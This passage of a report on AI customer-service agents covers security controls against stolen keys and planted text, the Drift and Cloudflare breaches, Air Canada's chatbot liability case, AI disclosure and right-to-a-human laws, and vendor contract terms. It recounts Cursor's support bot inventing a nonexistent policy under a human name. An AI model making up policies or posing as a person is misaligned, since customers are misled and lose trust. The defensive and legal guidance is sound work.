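These arrangements work only if customers use them. Many may give the assistant their password instead, and the shop may not be able to tell the assistant from the customer. Planted text could also mislead the assistant, so its key should be limited as tightly as the task allows. Software can file claims much faster than people, so the shop should also limit the number of claims per account.

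### Protections and their limits

Narrow permissions do the most to contain a breach, provided the company enforces them in its own systems. A limit that exists only in the vendor's software may not stop a thief who has stolen the vendor's key. Ideally, once a customer has passed the identity check, the company's order system would issue a key that opens only her record and expires after a few minutes. Older systems may offer only full access or none, in which case the company has to build a layer between them and the vendor's software to enforce the limits.

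The shop can also accept the vendor's key only from the vendor's own internet addresses. Salesloft said that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses, while the thieves connected from others. Clients that had enforced this restriction would probably have blocked the thieves. It would not stop an intruder working from inside the vendor's systems.

Changing keys frequently limits how long a stolen one is useful. Cloudflare now replaces the keys for its outside services every week. In Cloudflare's breach, about four and a half days passed between the first login and the theft, so a weekly change on a random day would have had roughly a 65% chance of happening before the theft. But the thief could have moved faster, or fetched the new key if they still had access to Drift's store.

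The shop needs a daily cap on the agent's total refunds as well as the $50 limit on each one, because a fraudster with 200 accounts could still take $10,000 under the $50 limit alone. Once the agent reaches the daily cap, any further claims, including honest ones, have to wait for staff.

Access to customer data needs a similar cap. If the shop has a million customers and its agent normally opens about 2,700 records a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy every customer's record under a daily limit of 5,000. With no limit, a thief might need only minutes, as at Cloudflare. The shop would have to raise the limit at Christmas, and a patient thief could stay below it.

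A person should approve any agent request that the company can't undo, such as closing an account or sending a large payment. This only helps if the person checks the request. Forrester's *Inside The Odido Breach* cites media reports that the Odido worker approved a fraudulent login request. A worker who approves 300 requests a day, nearly all of them legitimate, will probably stop reading them. The company should therefore require approval for only a few serious acts and show the approver the evidence as well as the agent's summary.

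Deleting transcripts sooner leaves less to steal. With a million contacts a year, a vendor that keeps transcripts for three years holds three million, while one that deletes them after 30 days holds about 82,000. The company still needs some records for disputes, for counting repeat contacts and for improving the agent, but it can keep its own copy with names and account details removed. It also has to ask about copies held by the model developer and in backups. Some data should never be stored. Cloudflare's customers pasted keys into their messages without being asked, and the scanning tools it wrote after the theft could instead remove such secrets from incoming messages before they are stored.

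Logs let the company find out what happened without waiting for the vendor. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from logs that survived the thief's attempt to hide it. Logs are less useful for stopping a theft in progress. The Drift thieves had working keys, so Salesforce let them in as it would have let in Drift. An alarm for large exports would have helped only if it had also blocked the key automatically, because no one could have responded within three minutes.

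Outside security tests can find what the vendor has missed, as Noma's work on Agentforce did. Salesloft's website now lists a yearly outside audit and a yearly test in which specialists try to break in. The intrusion at Drift lasted from 22 March to 5 September 2025, so one of the same length could fall entirely between two yearly tests. A buyer should ask when the last test took place and whether it covered the stored keys and prompt injection as well as the website. The buyer should also repeat its own tests whenever the agent gains a new tool, because a tool that reads customers' attachments or sends emails can open a new route for attackers.

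## Settling liability, legal duties and the contract

A company whose AI agent misleads a customer is usually legally responsible, even if a vendor built and runs the agent. The few rulings so far and the newer statutes support this. They also determine what the company should ask for in its contract with the vendor.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot wrongly replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada accepted no claims after the trip, and the reply linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought a ticket for C$794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for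 C$845.38.

Moffatt applied for the lower fare on 17 November, within the 90 days. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund. Moffatt then claimed C$880 before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

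Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Many accounts, including National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, report that the airline called the chatbot a separate entity, but that was Rivers's description of what the argument amounted to. He called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website and the company responsible for everything on it.

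The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. Air Canada finally argued that its contract terms ruled out the claim, but it never gave the tribunal a copy. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether clearer terms could protect a company.

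Rivers awarded C$650.88 for the difference in fares, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. The award is C$20 too low because the decision contains two C$10 errors in adding up the fares.

Small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, and National Magazine doubts that the rules on corporate liability for AI will be made in small claims. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. That matters little for the main point, because Rivers relied on the website being Air Canada's, but it could matter for negligence. Air Canada offered no evidence of how it had checked the chatbot, whereas a company that had tested its agent thoroughly could argue that it took reasonable care and that the mistake was one of the few that remained. It's uncertain whether a court would accept this, so the company should keep its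 test records.

The ruling also suggests which wrong answers a company must pay for. Without the chatbot's answer, Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at full price. If the kettle shop's agent wrongly promises a customer $60 and she spends nothing because of it, she may have no claim for misrepresentation. The shop would often still do better to pay her, since a dispute takes up staff time. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer quoted by National Magazine, asked whether Air Canada would have been better off settling. For C$880, it almost certainly would have been.

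### Cursor's invented login policy

A company can lose customers over a policy its AI agent invented, even if nobody brings a legal claim. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, found that it logged them out when they switched devices. One wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied by email that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as quoted by eWeek. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that no such policy existed and that Sam was an AI bot.

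The user's account spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and other users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Co-founder Michael Truell acknowledged on Reddit that a "front-line AI support bot" had given an incorrect response, and apologised. According to Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*, the company then had to refund affected users, label its AI replies and fix the real bug, a fault on slow connections.

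The bot had no documented explanation for the logouts and made one up. Its human name then led customers to believe that an employee had confirmed the policy. Labelling the bot as AI might have led readers to doubt the answer sooner, though it would not have corrected it.

### Why a vendor doesn't take the blame

The customer buys from the shop and has no contract with its AI vendor. She also can't see which company's software is answering. A court that holds a company responsible for its website has little reason to excuse it because a vendor supplied the chatbot.

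Some American states have barred Air Canada's argument by statute. In Utah, a company can't defend a consumer-protection claim by arguing that generative AI made the false statement. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company can still argue that it took care, or that something else caused the loss.

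A customer may be able to sue the vendor as well, and the clearest examples involve call recordings. In February 2025, a federal judge in California let callers to companies including Verizon and Hulu pursue Google under the state's wiretapping law, because Google's contact-centre software had processed their calls. In August 2025, another judge allowed a similar claim against ConverseNow, whose AI had taken a caller's order for a Domino's pizza. Both were early rulings that didn't decide who was right. They depended partly on whether the vendor could use, or had used, the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its products. The law allows $5,000 for each violation, so a contract clause about training data can affect liability as well as privacy.

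Regulators have also acted against sellers of this software. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Air AI, which sold AI that it claimed could replace human sales and service staff. The FTC accused it of misleading small businesses about their likely earnings and refund guarantees. Such an action may recover some of a buyer's money, but it doesn't relieve the buyer of its duties to its own customers.

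### Telling customers they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required AI systems that deal directly with people to identify themselves as AI. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the law amending the Act that summer postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but left this duty alone. Many companies had expected the duty to be delayed too. Authorities can fine a company that breaches the duty up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

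The duty to tell customers they are dealing with an AI falls on the "provider". Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the vendor is normally the provider if a company uses its product without modifying it. A company is itself a provider if it builds its own agent and uses it under its own name, or if it modifies an existing system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. A client that has a vendor build an agent to order could also qualify, because the definition covers anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name. The simplest course is for the contract to require the vendor to build in the notice, and for the client to check that customers see it.

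The guidelines are specific about customer service:

| Situation | Is a notice necessary? |
|---|---|
| An AI agent answers chats, emails or calls | Yes |
| A worker uses an agent-assist tool and talks to the customer | No |
| The AI drafts replies, and a worker properly reviews and sends each one | No |
| The AI replies, and a supervisor could step in | Yes |
| A rule-based system sends fixed replies | No, because it isn't AI |

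Alibaba's arrangement on Taobao, where workers supervised the agent and could take over, would therefore need a notice in Europe. The Commission also rejects the argument that everyone recognises a help-desk chatbot. It limits the exception for "obvious" cases to cases where there is almost no doubt.

A phone agent should state at the start that it is an AI. An audible tone alone isn't enough, nor is a line in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant", or a general statement that a website uses AI. One clear notice will usually do, but the European Commission considers reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as complaints handling, insurance and financial advice. The agent must also say that it is an AI whenever a customer asks. A bot that signed itself "Sam" with no AI label, as Cursor's did, would now break the rule in Europe.

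Since August, the Act has also required companies that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. The Act defines emotion recognition by the use of biometric data such as the voice, so the duty covers software that detects anger in a caller's tone but not software that looks for angry words in a chat. This affects companies that use signs of frustration to decide when to transfer a customer. The Act generally prohibits companies from using the same voice software on their own workers.

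The Act also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text and audio, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. The guidelines make exceptions for fleeting real-time sessions, so the rule may matter more for emails an agent writes than for calls. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities will handle most enforcement.

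In the United States, the duty to disclose AI depends on the state. Since 2019, California has prohibited online bots from concealing that they are bots in order to sell something. Utah requires a company to disclose its AI if the customer clearly asks, and requires licensed professionals to disclose it from the start in some sensitive conversations. Since September 2025, Maine has required a clear notice wherever a reasonable customer might otherwise think the AI was a person. A company that serves the whole country can comply with all three laws, and with the basic European notice requirement, by having the agent say it is an AI in its first sentence. This adds a few seconds to each call, which is probably cheaper than maintaining different scripts.

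### The right to reach a person

A notice that a customer is talking to an AI doesn't get her to a human. Few laws require companies to connect customers to one, and the strongest is Spain's Law 10/2025, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2025). It covers utilities, transport, postal and some other basic services of any size. It also covers other companies selling to consumers in Spain, wherever they are based, if they have at least 250 staff, turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. The law applies whether a company runs its customer service itself or outsources it.

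Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, as Salvador (2026), in *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención*, notes. The law's preamble mentions six months, but its operative text gives twelve. From then on:

- a company can't use bots or answering machines as its only customer service
- a bot must offer the option of a person at any point in the conversation, from the start
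- 95% of customers who ask for a person must get one, "on average", in under three minutes
- a customer who is unhappy with the worker can ask for a supervisor
- the company can't cut off a call because the wait has become long

The three-minute rule makes it expensive to cut staff to the minimum. Suppose an agent sends 60 customers an hour to staff, and each takes ten minutes. That is enough work to keep ten people busy, but because customers arrive at random, the standard queueing formula shows that ten would fall steadily behind. With 12, about 75% of customers would get through within three minutes, and it takes 15 to pass 95%. A company a tenth of the size has work for one person but needs three on duty to pass 95%. Smaller companies could therefore save money by sharing an outsourcer's staff.

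The law also requires companies to document their service quality every year and have an outside auditor confirm that each measurement is within 5% of the true value. They can't send a satisfaction survey until they have resolved the customer's problem. This would rule out a survey sent when an agent closes a chat but the customer still has no refund, even though the answers would be most informative then. The company also bears the burden of proving that it complied, so it needs a record of when each customer asked for a person and when one answered.

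Spanish banks follow their own version of these rules, which also bans automated systems as the only channel and requires access to a human. A bank must answer customers as soon as its means allow, but there is no fixed three-minute limit.

Two EU-wide rules give customers a narrower right to deal with a person. Under the data protection law (GDPR), people can ask for human intervention when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Closing someone's bank account may qualify, but refusing a claim over a $60 kettle probably doesn't. A directive on financial services sold at a distance, which member states had to apply from 19 June 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention when a seller uses tools such as chatbots to explain a product before the sale. The right continues after the sale only in justified cases.

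### AI voices in calls the company makes

In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Companies therefore need a customer's consent before their AI calls the customer's mobile, except in emergencies and some exempt cases. For sales calls, the consent must be in writing. Customers can claim $500 for each unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the company knowingly broke the law, so making 10,000 payment reminder calls without consent could cost at least $5 million. The Supreme Court decided in 2025 that district courts needn't follow the FCC's reading of the Act, so a court could disagree, but few companies would want to risk a lawsuit to find out.

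The rule covers calls that the company places, so it doesn't apply when the kettle customer rings the shop, but it does if the shop's agent calls her back. The shop can solve this by having the agent ask her whether an AI may call, and recording her answer.

The FCC has also changed how customers withdraw consent to calls and texts. According to Gayed (2026), *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect*, companies have been able since 25 November 2026 to treat a customer's refusal of one kind of informational call or text as covering only that kind. A customer can stop payment reminders and still receive fraud alerts. An AI agent needs a tool that records which kinds the customer refused, or it may cancel all of them or none.

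### American proposals on offshore and AI call centres

The Keep Call Centers in America Act would go much further than any American rule now in force. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced it in July 2025, according to GovInfo's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), and there is a House version. Companies would have to disclose their use of AI at the start of a contact and transfer customers to a person in the United States on request. According to Financial Services Perspectives, these requirements would apply whether the company or a vendor ran the service, and companies would have to certify compliance to the FTC each year.

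The bill would also discourage offshoring. An employer would have to give the Department of Labor 120 days' notice before moving call-centre work abroad and would be named on a public list, as Senator Gallego's office (2025) explains in *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section*. Companies on the list would lose access to new federal grants and guaranteed loans. Most of the rules would take effect a year after the president signed the bill, according to congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*.

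wtfvote.us' *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* lists no action on the Senate bill after its referral to committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, though its sponsors could introduce it again.

The FCC has a separate proposal, not yet adopted, for phone, internet, cable and satellite companies. FCC (2026) includes ideas such as disclosing where a call centre is, letting customers transfer to one in the United States, and keeping calls about some sensitive information in the country. Mondaq's *FCC Proposes Sweeping New Call Center Onshoring Rules* also reports a possible 30% limit on calls handled abroad. According to Steptoe's *Press 1 for America*, the commission is also considering extending some rules to any business covered by the Telephone Consumer Protection Act.

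If adopted, a cap on foreign call centres could speed up automation. A phone company that could send only 30% of its calls abroad at $2 each, and paid $15 for each of the rest, would spend an average of $11.10 a call. That is far above the $3.28 at which the AI agent broke even in the earlier example, so the agent would clearly be worth using unless the final rules also restrict AI.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Must the company disclose the AI? | Can the customer insist on a person? |
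|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Yes, unless it is obvious | No |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | Companies must comply by 28 December 2026 | Not under this law, but the AI Act applies | Yes, at any point |
| EU directive on distance financial services | Applies since 19 June 2026 | Not under this directive, but the AI Act applies | Yes, mainly before the sale |
| California, Utah and Maine | In force | In some circumstances | No |
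| FCC ruling on AI voices | In force since 2024 | Not specifically, but the company needs consent | No |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Bill | Yes | Yes, one in the United States |
| FCC proposal on call centres | Proposal | Concerns location | Yes, one in the United States |

### Banks and their suppliers

Financial regulation covers firms' contracts with suppliers as well as their conversations with customers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Under DORA, a bank that hires a technology supplier remains fully responsible for meeting its own obligations and must keep a register of all its contracts with such suppliers.

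DORA also prescribes much of the contract, which must state where the supplier processes data, what service levels apply, how the bank gets its data back if the supplier becomes insolvent, and how either side can end the agreement. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs rights to inspect and audit the supplier, tested contingency plans, and a transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the bank moves the service elsewhere. An agent that only gives branch opening hours would hardly count as critical, but one that blocks stolen cards probably would. A bank may therefore have to renegotiate the contract when it gives an existing agent new tools.

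In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued joint guidance on outside suppliers in June 2023. It covers similar topics, from checking a supplier to ending the contract, but it sets out principles for banks to apply according to risk and has no list of compulsory clauses. Under the guidance, using a supplier doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law.

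That responsibility affects an agent's instructions as well as the contract. When an American customer reports an unauthorised electronic payment, federal rules generally give the bank ten business days to investigate, or longer if it provisionally refunds the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in 2023 that a chatbot might not recognise when a customer is invoking a legal right like this. A customer who tells the agent "I never bought this" may have started the ten-day period, even if the agent treats her message as a general question. The bank should test its agent on indirect wording like hers and make sure the contract requires the vendor to pass on reports of unauthorised payments the same day.

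### Who pays for a wrong promise

The company has to compensate the customer, and its contract with the vendor determines whether it can recover the money. Standard software terms offer little help. Salesforce's main services agreement has long capped its total liability at what the buyer paid for the service in the 12 months before the first incident, and excluded lost profits, revenue and goodwill. OpenAI's 2023 business terms used a similar 12-month cap and made the buyer responsible for judging whether the model's output was accurate.

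These terms suit ordinary software better than AI agents. When a database fails, the client mostly loses time, but a faulty agent can make thousands of commitments in the client's name before anyone notices.

The contract should first settle who pays for a wrong answer. The company should pay if its help article gives the wrong returns period, and the vendor should pay if the article is right but the agent contradicts it. Some cases fall between these, such as Air Canada's, where the website contained the right answer but its chatbot gave the wrong one. A log of the documents and instructions the agent received will usually show which case applies. The company therefore needs a right to those logs, because otherwise it would have to prove the vendor's fault with evidence that only the vendor holds.

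Suppose the company from the earlier example, with a million contacts a year, pays the vendor $500,000 a year for resolutions and $100,000 in platform fees, or $600,000 in total. After a model update, the agent tells 10,000 customers over three weeks that they can return goods after the deadline. The company honours the promises at a cost of $100 each.

| Loss | Total | Most the vendor would pay | Least the company would pay |
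|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong returns promises, with a cap of 12 months' fees | $1 million | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| The same, in the third month of the contract | $1 million | $150,000 | $850,000 |
| Theft of a million customers' records, at $5 each | $5 million | $600,000 | $4.4 million |
| The same theft, with a separate cap of five times the annual fees | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million |

These are the best cases, because the vendor may dispute that it was at fault or that the refunds were a direct loss. The second row uses a cap based on fees already paid, and the company has paid for only three months. New agents are also the most likely to make mistakes. A buyer can fix this by basing the cap on a full year's expected fees, with a minimum amount.

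The data-theft loss above the cap would wipe out more than eight years of the $525,000 annual saving in the earlier example, so large buyers ask for a separate, higher cap on data breaches. But a higher cap helps only up to the amount the vendor can pay. If a theft affected 700 clients, as the one at Drift may have, and each could claim $3 million, the vendor would owe $2.1 billion. A buyer should ask how much insurance the vendor has and whether all its clients share one policy limit.

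Insurance for the agent's own mistakes is fairly new. Since 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London have offered a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays when an AI system performs worse than the insurer expected at the outset. It would cover an agent that got worse after an update, but not one that kept making errors at the expected rate. Some insurers have begun excluding AI from ordinary liability policies, so a company should check its own policy before launch.

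### The other clauses

The table matches the main risks of an AI agent to contract terms a company could ask for. The periods are suggestions, and a small client will get fewer of the terms than a large one.

| Risk | Clause |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model and the agent behaves differently | 30 days' notice for any model that makes decisions about money or identity, and a right to test first and postpone the change |
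| Somebody changes the agent's instructions | Only named employees of the client can approve changes, and the vendor keeps every version |
| The vendor bills for problems it didn't solve | Access to transcripts of billed contacts, and credits for customers who return |
| The vendor uses recordings to train its models | No use beyond serving this client without written permission, binding on subcontractors |
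| The agent has weaknesses the vendor hasn't found | A right to test it, including with prompt injection, and to see outside audit reports |
| A thief gets into the vendor's systems | Notice within 24 hours of a suspected breach, and immediate cancellation of the keys |
| The vendor brings in new subcontractors | Advance notice and a right to object |
| The vendor becomes insolvent or a competitor buys it | Regular exports during the contract, and a right to leave if control changes |
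| The client wants to leave | Export of procedures, records and corrections, with the agent running during the move |

A notice period for model changes needs an exception for emergencies. If a model developer's service fails on Black Friday, a retailer would rather have its vendor switch models at once than wait 30 days. The contract can let the vendor switch in an emergency to a model the client has already tested, provided the vendor reports the switch the same day.

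The clause on recordings has to cover what the vendor could do with them as well as what it intends to do. In the California case, Google argued that its terms stopped it from using callers' conversations without its client's permission, but the judge found it enough at that stage that Google was able to use them. A client can reduce the risk by having the vendor keep the client's recordings apart from the vendor's development systems, and by telling callers at the start which company's software is listening. Written terms against training are easy to get. OpenAI's 2023 business terms already ruled out using clients' content to improve its services unless they agreed, so a specialist vendor that refuses such terms may be asking for more than its own model supplier does.

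The contract needs to include testing rights because standard software terms often forbid customers to probe the system for weaknesses. Without permission, the kettle shop could break its contract by checking whether a planted message can mislead its own agent. The vendor can reasonably ask the shop to test a separate copy of the system to avoid disturbing other clients.

Notice periods for breaches should start when the vendor suspects a theft. Under GDPR, a company has 72 hours after learning of a breach to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Its supplier must tell the company "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. If Cloudflare had been told of the Drift theft earlier, it could have replaced the other keys in the stolen records sooner.

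A vendor's insolvency is harder to deal with by contract. A clause that lets the client end the contract because the vendor has gone bankrupt is often unenforceable in the United States. The traditional precaution of depositing the vendor's source code with a third party is of limited use for an agent that also depends on paid models, hosting and the vendor's engineers. Monthly copies of the procedures, transcripts and test conversations are more practical, because the client can use them even if the vendor shuts down.

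Standard exit terms are short. Salesforce's agreement, for example, has given departing customers 30 days to ask for their data. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives clients of cloud services a right to switch with no more than two months' notice, and from 12 January 2027 it bans switching charges. The act should help a client retrieve its transcripts, but it doesn't oblige a vendor to hand over trade secrets, and it gives less protection for services built mostly to order for one client, so the client may be unable to take the working agent with it. The contract should therefore define the client's property broadly enough to include the routines the vendor wrote from the client's procedures and the corrections made since launch.

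A company with little bargaining power should push first for the logs, the breach notice and the exports, which a vendor can easily grant. It can limit many of the other losses through controls in its own systems. In the example of the wrong returns promises, about 480 customers a day claimed refunds averaging $100. If the company had limited the agent to $5,000 of refunds a day, most of those claims would have gone to staff on the first day, and they would soon have noticed hundreds of customers citing a rule that didn't exist. If they had stopped the agent after two days, the loss would have been about $95,000, well within even the cap that applies in the third month.
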